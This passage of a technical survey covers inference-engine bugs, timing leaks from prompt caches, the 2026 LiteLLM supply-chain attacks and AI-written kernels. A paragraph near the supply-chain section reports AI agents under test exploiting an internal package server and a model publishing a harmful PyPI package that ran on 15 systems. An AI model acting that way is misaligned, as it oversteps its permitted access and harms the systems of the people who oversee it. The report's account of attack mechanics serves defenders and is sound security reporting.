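Two researchers worked through half the reports together to develop categories for symptoms and causes. They then classified the other half separately, and a third researcher settled disagreements. The two agreed closely, scoring 0.927 for symptoms and 0.873 for causes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

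| Symptom | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 65% |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 13% |
| A feature fails | 107 | 11% |
| Abnormal speed or resource use | 53 | 6% |
| The engine stops responding | 35 | 4% |
| Silent error | 12 | 1% |

The cases add up to 932 because a few bugs had more than one symptom. Unexpected output and silent errors together make up about 14 percent. Liu and colleagues emphasise that over 35 percent of bugs showed symptoms other than a crash, but that figure includes frozen engines and broken features, which users notice quickly.

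Even most of the unexpected output was easy to notice. In 102 cases the engine produced the wrong tokens, and in 85 of these the text was garbled, meaningless, repetitive or of a strange length. In the other 17, the answers changed between engines or settings even though the user had switched off all randomness. One of these came from a mistake in how vLLM encoded each token's position, which made its answers differ from the original model's. A user could easily have mistaken the difference for harmless rounding.

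Bug reports probably understate the problem, because somebody has to notice a fault before reporting it. Users will complain about pages of the letter "e", but they may believe a fluent answer with a wrong number, or blame the model for the mistake. Eight of the 12 silent errors arose when software converted a model to another format. In one, llama.cpp produced a new file from a damaged model file without a warning.

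Faults in the engine's own functions caused about 41 percent of the cases, most often because a developer had implemented an algorithm incorrectly. These faults were also the main cause of wrong output. Another 29 percent came from the environment, such as an unsupported chip or an incompatible library version, and 23 percent came from configuration. Only 39 cases involved mistakes in handling simultaneous work, but these are hard to reproduce, and a user who sends one request at a time may never trigger them.

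### Testing many requests at once

Zhao and colleagues built a fuzzer called GRIEF to look for this kind of fault. Fuzzers test software by trying huge numbers of varied inputs. Most change one input at a time, but GRIEF changes the timing and combination of many requests, because a request that is harmless alone can cause problems when it overlaps with others.

Each input is a "trace", a list of events and their exact times. An event can send a request, cancel it, disconnect the client or wait. GRIEF changes the time between events, adds and removes events, and joins parts of different traces. For instance, it may join a part that fills the KV cache to one that sends a burst of requests, so that the engine has to reuse memory when little is free. Labels mark which requests contain the same prompt, so GRIEF can send one prompt under different conditions and compare the answers.

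GRIEF uses three checks. The first runs after every trace and looks for visible problems, such as a request that never finishes, a long delay, corrupted text or memory that the engine fails to release. The second repeats suspicious traces under controlled conditions and compares the answers token by token. The third tracks individual blocks of the KV cache, where the engine allows it, and looks for blocks that the wrong request has reused. This third check can find a fault before any answer changes, and GRIEF reports such a finding only if it recurs in at least two thirds of the repeat runs.

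The second check has to distinguish a real fault from rounding. GRIEF finds the first position where the original and repeated answers differ, then looks at the probabilities in the repeated run:

difference = log(probability of the repeated run's token) − log(probability of the original token)

GRIEF dismisses the case if the original token is among the most likely candidates and the difference between the two tokens' log probabilities (natural log) is below a set tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1. If the repeated run gives its own token a probability of 0.41 and the original token 0.40, the difference is about 0.02, and rounding is a reasonable explanation. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.001, the difference is 6.8, and rounding could hardly have produced the original token.

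This rule prevents many false alarms but can also miss real faults. A fault might change the scores only slightly, but enough to change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks. GRIEF would then dismiss it, even if the rest of the answer went badly wrong.

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities. The engines' developers confirmed 10 of them, and two received CVE numbers. Their paper's table lists only 13, including all 10 confirmed cases. In seven of the 13, requests corrupt each other's state. Four others slow the server down, and two crash or freeze it.

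The runs used a small model, with half a billion weights, on one fast GPU. This let GRIEF try many traces quickly and makes an overloaded machine an unlikely cause of the failures. But eight hours of runs on two engines are too little to tell how common such faults are. Large services also split their models over many GPUs, which may add other faults or avoid some of these.

### Did one user's request corrupt another's answer?

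The most worrying finding comes from Zhao and colleagues, who report that vLLM sometimes let one request use KV cache data left over from another. To measure the effect, they gave school mathematics problems to a larger model, with eight billion weights. They ran each problem alone, beside an ordinary request, and beside a request that triggered the suspected fault, with ten trials for each condition.

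In one problem, a woman receives gifts of 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits, and the model has to find the total. When the server processed this problem alone, the model correctly answered 87. When the server processed it together with the trigger request, the model left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. The wrong answer was fluent and well laid out, and the server reported no error.

Another example is weaker evidence because the model never gave the wrong answer recorded for it. It reached the correct answer, 20, but then kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space, and the scoring program took the last number in the text, 40, as its answer. The extra rechecking was still a real change in behaviour.

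CVE-2026-7141, the flaw that Zhao and colleagues cite for this experiment, is now disputed. GCVE (2026) describes it as vLLM using memory without first setting its contents, and marks the record as disputed in an update of 25 August 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* quotes an unnamed third party who argues that ordinary batching could explain the different answers, because vLLM may group requests differently and so use different kernels. OSV adds that the proposed patch did not fix the issue. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7141* still describes a moderate flaw that is difficult to exploit but might expose information or stop the service.

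Two details of the experiment fit the batching explanation. The wrong answers stayed identical when Zhao and colleagues replaced the text of the trigger request with two unrelated texts, and they concluded that the attacker's words do not leak into the victim's answer. Rounding could produce the same pattern, because it depends on the size and shape of a batch and not on the words in it. In the baby outfits example, the two answers first differ where one says "24 times 2" and the other "24 multiplied by 2", before any mistake appears. A model could easily assign these two wordings almost equal probability.

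There is also evidence against rounding as the cause. Answers stayed the same when an ordinary request ran alongside, although the batch may then have had a different shape. GRIEF's second check should have removed near-ties. Zhao and colleagues say that the developers reproduced and acknowledged all seven faults of this type, so the dispute over one CVE does not settle the other cases. Repeating the experiment with vLLM's batch-invariant setting would help, because rounding could not be the cause if the wrong answers remained.

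Of the two explanations, only leftover data from another customer would be a security problem, because it would break the separation between customers. Either way, the person asking about baby outfits gets a wrong answer. If rounding is responsible, a correctly working server turned a right answer into a wrong one because of who else was using it. Rounding should correct about as many answers as it spoils, so it doesn't necessarily make the model worse on average.

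### Slow answers and delayed crashes

GRIEF also found a request that almost stopped vLLM from serving other clients. Zhao and colleagues ran eight ordinary clients, whose requests normally received a first token after about 12 milliseconds. A ninth client then repeatedly sent a valid but unusual request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the ordinary requests received a first token, with a median delay of 18.8 seconds. After the unusual requests stopped, the delay returned to 12 milliseconds.

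Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 1,361-fold increase, but their published medians give a factor of about 1,550. Both figures understate the damage because they exclude requests that never received a token. The server stayed up and reported no error throughout.

The unusual request gave the CPU more work at every step, and the operating system kept interrupting the part of vLLM that directs the GPU. During these interruptions the GPU was idle and every customer waited, so a long queue was not the only cause of the delay. Fairer scheduling inside vLLM would not help, because the scheduler cannot run while the operating system has paused it.

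The third case is a crash in SGLang that involves adapters, which are small add-ons to a model's weights. An engine can serve several adapters at once, but each batch can include only a limited number. GRIEF found a trace of 53 events that made SGLang's scheduler lose track of which adapters the engine had loaded. The scheduler then built a batch that exceeded the limit, and the server shut down.

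Every request in the trace was valid. The crash required a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, a mixture of adapters, and six requests for one adapter within a few milliseconds. GRIEF found this combination in about two minutes, and the trace crashes a fresh server in about ten seconds. The cause of a crash can go unnoticed. Here, SGLang kept answering other requests for a while after the mistake, so its logs showed normal work until the crash.

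### What response times reveal

Even when the cache works correctly, it can reveal what other people have written. With prefix caching, the first token arrives sooner if the engine has already processed the start of the prompt. An attacker can send a guess and measure the delay. A short delay suggests that somebody recently sent the same text.

This works best when the attacker already knows most of a prompt. Suppose a law firm's software starts every request with the same sentence, followed by a client's name. An attacker who knows the sentence could try one name after another. The method is less useful for unfamiliar text. vLLM reuses only complete blocks of 16 tokens, so the attacker must guess a whole block correctly. Each guess also enters the cache, so repeating a guess would be fast whether or not it was right. Changes in server load add noise to the timings.

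Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested commercial services for this leak in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They compared response times for new prompts and for prompts that a service should have cached, and used separate accounts to find out who shared a cache. Seven providers, including OpenAI, shared cached prompts between all their users. The researchers told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between customers or publicly explaining their caching rules.

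An operator can stop the leak between customers by giving each one a separate cache, for instance with vLLM's secret salt. The engine must then process the same prompt again for each customer who sends it, which takes more time and money. People within one company may still share a cache and could learn about each other's prompts.

### Faults in a commercial service

The clearest evidence of wrong answers outside a laboratory comes from Anthropic. In late August 2025 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests after an update to its inference software. The problem lasted 56.5 hours, according to Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Willison found the case notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic reversed the update, but the problems continued.

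On 17 September, Anthropic published a fuller account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Three separate faults had overlapped, each affecting different models and customers.

The first began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to the load balancer on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because the system tends to keep a user on the same server.

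The second fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of Anthropic's TPU servers. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious error. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, which matches the dates in the earlier announcement, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third problem had a longer history. To choose a token, Claude's software first narrows the list to the most likely candidates. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token was sometimes missing from this list. They later traced the problem to the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU. To save time, the compiler ran some steps with 32-bit numbers and others with 16-bit numbers, so different steps could identify different tokens as the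 most likely.

The engineers had added a temporary repair in December. On 26 August 2025 they replaced it with what they believed was a proper solution. But the temporary repair had also been hiding a second compiler fault. This fault sometimes made a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong ones, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the method, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

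Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list Opus 3 among the affected models until 12 September. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact, slightly slower one. It gives no figure for the share of requests affected by the second or third fault.

Anthropic had tests in place and still missed all three. It blames this partly on "noisy evaluations". Random variation in test scores can mask a small fault. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a correctly served model gets 80 percent right. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong server and every one of them fails, the score drops by only 0.64 points.

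Anthropic gives other reasons why the faults were hard to find. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a bad token may not spoil the final answer. The company's privacy rules limit when engineers can read users' conversations, which made it harder to find examples. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints did not seem to have a common cause. A test on a separate machine could not have found the routing fault. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

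Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. They were able to catch it because the company has millions of users and some of the errors were strange enough to report. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model for fifty people would have far fewer complaints to learn from.

Finding the faulty part is difficult even after someone has noticed a problem. Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Microservices*, introduced four types of fault into a serving stack built on vLLM and tested 24 automated methods of locating the cause. Methods that combined several kinds of data did best. Tracing each request through the system, a common approach for web services, largely failed. An inference server does much of its work inside a single program that handles many requests together, so there is less of a path to trace.

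Quality can also decline because of faults outside the serving stack. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed another series of complaints to the products around the model and said the company's inference software was unaffected. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. It later added an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced scores on one test by 3 percent. A bug also made Claude Code repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning, so Claude seemed forgetful.

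That bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers took more than a week to find it. Users made much the same complaint in 2025 and 2026, that Claude seemed to have become worse. Only Anthropic could examine its servers and rule out a fault in the inference software, so outsiders have to rely on its account of how the two cases differed.

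## How does hostile code enter through packages, model files and build tools?

In a supply-chain attack, harmful code reaches its target through something the target installs or builds with, so the attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in the inference engine. Attackers did this twice in 2026 with the LiteLLM gateway. The March attack began with a security scanner, and the October attack began with a key that LiteLLM's engineers had published by mistake.

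### How a dependency reaches a server

Most Python packages come from PyPI, a public registry where anyone can open an account and publish. A developer lists the packages a program needs, and an installer, usually pip, downloads them.

The installer first chooses a version of each package. The developer can name an exact version (called pinning), allow a range, or name no version. The installer takes the newest version allowed unless something rules it out. It also fetches indirect dependencies, which the developer never named but the listed packages require. Suppose a program needs a toolkit that requires LiteLLM but accepts any version. If someone publishes a harmful version of LiteLLM at 10:39, installing the program at 10:40 is unsafe, even though it was safe at 10:38 and the developer has changed nothing since.

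A package installer unpacks a package's files into a folder from which Python loads code. A harmful package usually does nothing until a program loads it, but one exception is a package that includes a .pth file. Whenever Python starts, it reads every .pth file in that folder and executes certain lines in it. Developers use these files to adjust Python's settings, but an attacker can use one to run code in every Python program that shares the folder.

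A build pipeline, which automatically tests and packages software, usually puts a server's program and its dependencies into a container image. Cluster software such as Kubernetes then starts copies of that image on many machines, so one bad download during the build can reach every server that uses the image.

To publish a new version of a package, a developer or build pipeline sends PyPI a token, a long secret string. PyPI checks the token but not whether the uploaded files match the project's public source code. Anyone who steals the token can publish under the project's name. Many projects keep the token in their build pipeline, which makes the pipeline a good place to steal it.

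### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. Many projects run it in their build pipelines, as LiteLLM did.

On 1 March 2026, Aqua disclosed that attackers had broken into Trivy's systems for the first time, and it began replacing its credentials. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Aqua's explanation that the replacement took a few days and some old credentials still worked in the meantime, so an attacker who held one could have used it to copy the new ones.

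On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a harmful version of Trivy, 0.69.4. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that Aqua's own release system sent this version to the usual download sites, and that the group also pointed 76 of the 77 version labels on a component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build service to harmful code. Even projects that specified an older version by one of these labels received the attackers' code.

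The altered component searched the build machine's memory and files for credentials, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled Aqua's. If that failed and the component had found a usable GitHub token, it created a public repository and uploaded the stolen data there for the attackers to collect.

TeamPCP used the stolen credentials to reach more projects. By 20 March it was spreading a worm (a program that copies itself) through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The worm took a developer's npm token, looked up which packages the token could publish, and released an infected version of each. On 23 March the group compromised tools from Checkmarx, another security company.

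LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest version of the Trivy scanner every time it ran. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, it neither pinned a version nor checked the file's checksum, a fingerprint that reveals any change. The harmful version of Trivy ran in the pipeline and took the credentials stored there. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff name as contributing factors LiteLLM's shared build environment and the release credentials kept there as permanent secrets. This setup let the scanner read a publishing token it did not need.

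PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written during the investigation, describes Trivy only as the believed origin.

### Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8

On the afternoon of 23 March, someone registered litellm.cloud, a web address resembling LiteLLM's real one. At 10:39 UTC the next day, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Hijacks LiteLLM's PyPI Package* notes that the project's GitHub page had no such release. A user who read the source code there would have found nothing wrong.

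In version 1.82.7, the harmful code was in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway server, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a file called litellm_init.pth, which ran the code whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM. An inference engine written in Python would have triggered it if it shared an environment with the package.

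Once they ran, both versions collected passwords, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. They encrypted the data so that only the attackers could read it, and sent it to the lookalike address. They also installed a program that kept checking another address for new code to run.

On a Kubernetes cluster, the malware looked for an account with enough permissions to start containers. If it found one, it tried to start a container on each machine, with full access to that machine's files. An attacker who succeeded would control the whole cluster, including any machines that ran an inference engine and held a model's weights.

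Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack because of a bug in the malware. His AI code editor, Cursor, automatically started an old plugin that needed LiteLLM but did not specify a version. According to FutureSearch, the plugin fetched version 1.82.8 at 10:58, six minutes after the upload.

The harmful .pth file started a second copy of Python to do its work in the background. But every copy of Python reads the .pth files when it starts, so the second copy started a third, and so on. Programmers call this a fork bomb. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* confirms that the attackers did not intend it. McMahon's laptop ran out of memory, and he forced it to restart at 11:09, after about 11,000 processes had started. The restart interrupted the malware while it was installing its permanent program, and left an empty file.

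McMahon then worked out the cause with the help of Claude Code. FutureSearch suspects that the attackers also used AI, and calls the bug the kind of sloppy mistake AI-written code often contains. This is a guess, and people have written accidental fork bombs for decades.

Without the bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for longer, but probably not much longer. OpenSourceMalware reports that several researchers found the harmful code independently. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) claims the company's automated tools blocked both versions within seconds, although this protected only their users.

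The attackers also tried to slow the response. They had taken over the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive, and someone used the owner's account to close the public warning as "not planned". More than 50 automated accounts then filled the discussion with meaningless comments.

### How long were they online, and how many people installed them?

LiteLLM states that the harmful versions were available for about 40 minutes. That would mean PyPI blocked them at about 11:19, ten minutes after McMahon restarted his laptop, which would have left him little time to find the cause and report it. Sonatype instead gives at least two hours, and NHS Digital gives 10:39 to 13:38, about three hours. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) also gives about three hours but puts the start of the attack at 8:30, two hours before the upload times in the other accounts, possibly because of a time zone error.

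The best-founded figure is 2 hours and 32 minutes. It comes from PyPI, which did the blocking, as relayed by the security consultancy lilMONSTER.

Download estimates vary even more. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000, and *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, from Shi's AI Notebook, gives 46,996 in 46 minutes. lilMONSTER cites a PyPI figure of more than 119,000, but that also includes downloads of Telnyx, a telephone package the same group attacked three days later. TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details* mentions claims of up to 500,000 but adds that the exact number is unknown.

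A rough calculation supports PyPI's figure of 119,000 harmful downloads. People normally download LiteLLM about 3 million times a day, or about 317,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes. lilMONSTER reports that 40 to 50 percent of users had not pinned their dependencies, which would mean between 127,000 and 158,000 harmful downloads. The smaller counts are plausible for a shorter period. The claim of 500,000 is hard to believe as a number of downloads. Even at Trend Micro's higher rate of 3.4 million a day, all versions together would have had only about 425,000 downloads in three hours.

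The number of affected machines could be higher or lower than the number of downloads. A build pipeline may download a package again for every test and then delete it, or download it once and copy it to a thousand servers.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack. The security company Hudson Rock analysed the archive in August and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A link to a company's domain doesn't prove that the attackers entered its systems, since the archive might hold only one employee's password. In an advisory that Openwall (2026) republished, PyPI told everyone who had installed and run the package to assume that the attackers had every credential the package could access.

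### The second LiteLLM attack

Attackers published a harmful release of LiteLLM in October, even though the company had made releases much harder to publish after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company had moved the release process to a private repository, begun signing its container images, and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish.

LiteLLM's final analysis, which The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises, traced the attack to an exposed master key for an experimental AI agent service. Someone at LiteLLM had published a configuration file containing the key on 27 May 2026. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled that one. LiteLLM had first suspected that the attackers found its engineers' GitHub tokens in log files.

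The agent service needed access to GitHub to propose changes to LiteLLM's code. Its engineers had given it a token belonging to the owner of the company's whole GitHub organisation, which allowed far more than that. On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to extract this token, then used it to steal the tokens of two other engineers.

That same month, LiteLLM had relaxed its rule about the office laptop so that any two engineers could publish fixes together. The attacker had enough tokens to act as both engineers. On 21 October, the attacker used one stolen account to start the release of version 1.107.0, another to approve it, and a third to delete the pipeline's records.

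The altered pipeline took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, whereas the real one is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the result. The signature was genuine, but it proved only which pipeline had built the files, not that the code was safe.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the attackers published | A PyPI token stolen from the build pipeline | GitHub tokens stolen from three people |
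| Official container images | Not affected | Affected |
| Time on PyPI | About 2 hours 30 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | Over 119,000, including Telnyx | About 49,000 |
| How people noticed | A laptop crashed | Security companies detected it within six minutes |

The October malware also ran whenever Python started. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* points out that even running pip to check for the bad version would trigger it. Security companies detected this attack far sooner than McMahon had detected the first, but the package stayed online for more than an hour and a half after they found it.

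### Other attacks on packages

An earlier attack, in December 2022, came closer to the inference engine. Many engines are built on PyTorch, which depends on a compiler called Triton to produce GPU kernels. PyTorch's daily test versions used a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own registry without reserving the name on PyPI. An attacker registered the name there, and pip installed the attacker's copy instead.

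People who used pip to install PyTorch's daily Linux version between 25 and 30 December received a program that copied files and login keys from their machines. The attack, which security engineers call dependency confusion, did not affect PyTorch's stable releases. An attacker can use a similar method with package names that a language model has invented, because a coding tool may try to install them.

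Worms became a larger problem in 2026. In May, one called Mini Shai-Hulud infected more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. According to LiteLLM, one of the two was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, which developers use to send requests to Mistral's models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral directly instead of through that package. Another worm, Miasma, followed in June. These attacks reached two OpenAI employees' devices, and the company replaced digital certificates, which computers use to verify identity.

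Hostile code can also enter through programming tools. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace offered a malicious Claude Code extension. Such an extension generally runs with the permissions of whoever installs it, and a developer's account often has access to source code and cloud services.

### Models are dependencies too

A downloaded model resembles a software package, though engineers often treat it as data. The weights usually come in a folder with a configuration file, the tokenizer's vocabulary and a chat template. An engine may execute some of these, as SGLang did with templates.

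Some models also come with Python files. An engine can load a model only if it has code for the model's architecture, so the publisher of a new architecture may include that code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, executes such code only if the user turns on a setting called "trust_remote_code". vLLM has the same setting. Once it is on, the publisher's code runs with the same access to the machine as the engine.

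Transformers downloads the latest version of a model unless the user specifies another. Suppose an engineer reads a model's Python files on Monday and finds them harmless. If an attacker takes over the publisher's account on Tuesday and changes the files, a server that downloads the model on Wednesday will run the attacker's code. The engineer can avoid this by specifying the exact version they read.

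A model can still carry hostile code when it has no Python files and its weights are in a safe format. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that flaws in three libraries could let code hidden in a model's metadata, the descriptive information that comes with the weights, run. The libraries were Nvidia's NeMo, which is used mainly for speech and language models, Salesforce's Uni2TS, which forecasts series of numbers such as sales, and FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL.

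All three relied on Hydra, a tool that builds parts of a program from a configuration file. The file names a Python function and the values to give it, and Hydra calls the function. This is convenient when developers write the file themselves, but these libraries passed Hydra information from the model, so anyone who published a model could choose which function to run. The vLLM flaw involving activation functions had a similar cause.

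The developers of all three libraries have issued fixes, and Palo Alto Networks knew of no attacks when it published its findings. None of the three is a general engine for serving chat models. Researchers who tried unfamiliar models on their own machines were most at risk, although a company offering speech recognition through NeMo could have loaded a harmful model on a server.

### Which attacks reached the servers?

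Many of these cases involve developers' machines and provide little evidence about serving stacks. McMahon's copy of LiteLLM came through a code editor plugin on a laptop, the OpenAI devices belonged to employees, and the malicious extension was meant for programmers. None of these three cases shows that harmful code ran on a machine that served a model.

An attacker can still reach a server through a developer's machine. In October, the LiteLLM attacker used a few people's GitHub tokens to publish container images that operators ran as gateways. An attacker who found similar tokens on a laptop could do the same if one or two people's accounts were enough to publish a release.

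The LiteLLM attacks did reach servers. Trend Micro reports that production systems running LiteLLM began to fail on 24 March, with processes multiplying and containers running out of memory. The bug that crashed McMahon's laptop caused the same symptoms. Trend Micro does not name the operators, but its account is plausible because LiteLLM is widely installed. Wiz found it in 36 percent of the cloud environments it has data on, though most of them may never have installed a harmful version.

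Operators who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe in March because the developers had pinned its dependencies. In October the image itself was harmful, and servers set to fetch whichever image was labeled "latest" or "main-stable" could have received it automatically.

Wiz also saw the October attackers begin testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials from build machines and Kubernetes machines, about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems. They checked whether the credentials gave access to AI models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running them. Criminals do this to use expensive models at someone else's expense, a practice security companies call LLMjacking.

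None of the published analyses of the two attacks reports stolen weights or altered answers. A gateway like LiteLLM normally does not hold weights, but prompts and answers pass through it, so someone who controlled it could have read or changed them. The malware was built to collect credentials, and in October it also tried to copy the provider keys from the gateway's database. Both versions could download further code, so the malware might have done more if the attackers had wanted something else.

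Some companies keep copies of public packages on an internal server so that machines without internet access can install software. This also lets them check new versions first, and briefly delaying new versions would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks. But the server becomes a target because many protected machines have to connect to it.

AI agents have also attacked this part of the supply chain. In 2026, agents that a laboratory was testing exploited an internal package server. In a separate case, Anthropic disclosed in July that one of its models had published a harmful package on PyPI during a misconfigured security test, and that the package ran on 15 systems. Laboratories therefore have to protect their package servers from the models they test as well as from outsiders.

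## How do AI models write serving software, and how is their work tested?

AI companies now let models write parts of the serving software, including code that handles customers' requests. Most of this code is kernels, which suit AI models because each has a narrow task and a measurable speed, and there is usually an older, slower program that gives the correct output.

*KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at Meta, estimates that writing a fast kernel by hand takes two to eight weeks of expert work for each version on each type of chip. Meta's advertising models run on GPUs from Nvidia and AMD and on the company's own chip, MTIA. New generations of hardware appear every 12 to 18 months, and much of the work then starts again.

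### How a model improves a kernel

An AI model rarely writes the fastest version at the first attempt. It works in a loop with a grader, an ordinary program that tests each attempt:

1. The model receives a reference implementation, which is a slower version that engineers believe is correct, and writes a version meant to run faster.
2. A compiler translates the new version into instructions for the chip. If this fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.
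3. The grader gives both versions the same inputs, usually random numbers, and compares the outputs.
4. If the outputs agree closely enough, the grader measures how long the new version takes.
5. The system keeps the fastest version that passed, and the model uses the measurements to plan its next attempt.

Because of rounding, the outputs rarely agree exactly, so graders allow a small difference. A common rule accepts an output if

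|new output − reference output| ≤ a + b × |reference output|

where engineers choose the tolerances a and b. If both are 0.01 and the reference gives 5, any output between 4.94 and 5.06 passes. Engineers have to use their judgement here. A strict tolerance rejects good kernels, and a loose one lets mistakes through.

The simplest loop always revises the latest version. Larger systems keep many earlier attempts and select which to develop further, so the search can recover from a bad idea. KernelEvolve does this and also looks up information about the chip while it works. That information is essential for MTIA, Meta's own chip, because the chip is proprietary and the models' training data included no code for it.

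### Kernels for commercial services

OpenAI reports in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) that GPT‑5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026, "autonomously rewrote and optimized our production kernels". The company says this and Sol's other kernel work cut the total cost of serving its models by 20 percent.

Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on the small draft model that proposes tokens in speculative decoding, and OpenAI says the results made token generation over 15 percent more efficient. Engineers used Sol to find imbalances in how the company spreads requests over its servers, and to choose engine settings for different kinds of traffic. OpenAI made all these measurements itself and published neither a method nor a baseline, so outsiders can't tell what human engineers would have achieved in the same time.

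*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI's report on its first chip, Jalapeño, compares AI-written and human-written versions of two selected parts of GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The parts were attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones, and mixture-of-experts, in which the model uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. The AI-written versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those by human experts.

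OpenAI points out that these figures do not apply to the whole model. If the selected parts take up half of the running time, making them 1.8 times faster would make the whole model only about 1.3 times faster.

Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that AI models raised the speed of one attention test from 0.31 percent of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94 percent in about 40 hours. OpenAI's own post of 25 August does not include this result. The 287-fold improvement mainly reflects how slow the first version was.

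A slow start is normal in this process. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's conference talk, explains that the AI system begins with kernels that already give correct results and then makes them fast. The final speed is therefore more informative than the ratio of final to starting speed. The final speed was 88.94 percent of the limit, so nobody could make the same operation more than about 12 percent faster on that chip.

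Outsiders have checked some of the results for whole models. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) describe visiting OpenAI's laboratory on behalf of the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis. They watched the speed tests and confirmed that models scored about as well on the Jalapeño chip as on Nvidia chips in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis did not run its full set of tests.

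Shan and colleagues also warn that the tests used single requests instead of long conversations, so they barely exercised the prefix cache and the software that routes requests. Faults in those parts can stay hidden until many requests overlap. OpenAI planned to begin using Jalapeño in its data centres by the end of 2026, so when it published the results, these kernels, unlike Sol's GPU kernels, had not yet been used to serve ordinary customers.

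Meta's *KernelEvolve* writes kernels for models that choose advertisements, which handle hundreds of trillions of predictions a day. It passed all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public test of kernel writing. It also wrote 160 standard operations for each of three types of chip, and all 480 versions passed. At best, its kernels ran 17 times faster than the same operations in PyTorch, but PyTorch's general-purpose code is easier to beat than a kernel that an expert has tuned for the task.

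Besides speed, Meta wanted the system to supply missing kernels. If a chip has no kernel for one small operation, Meta may have to run part of the model on separate CPU servers. For one advertising model, moving preparatory work to separate servers raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds. Even a mediocre kernel might have avoided much of that delay. Operators with unusual chips may therefore accept AI-written code because they would otherwise have none.

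Claude did similar work on Anthropic's AMD kernels. AI models have also helped rewrite Bun, the program that runs Claude Code on a user's computer, from Zig into Rust. Claude Code now uses the Rust version. The method therefore extends beyond kernels, although Bun isn't part of the inference server. When a model translates a finished program, the old version is the reference implementation, and engineers can reuse many of its tests.

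### Whole serving systems

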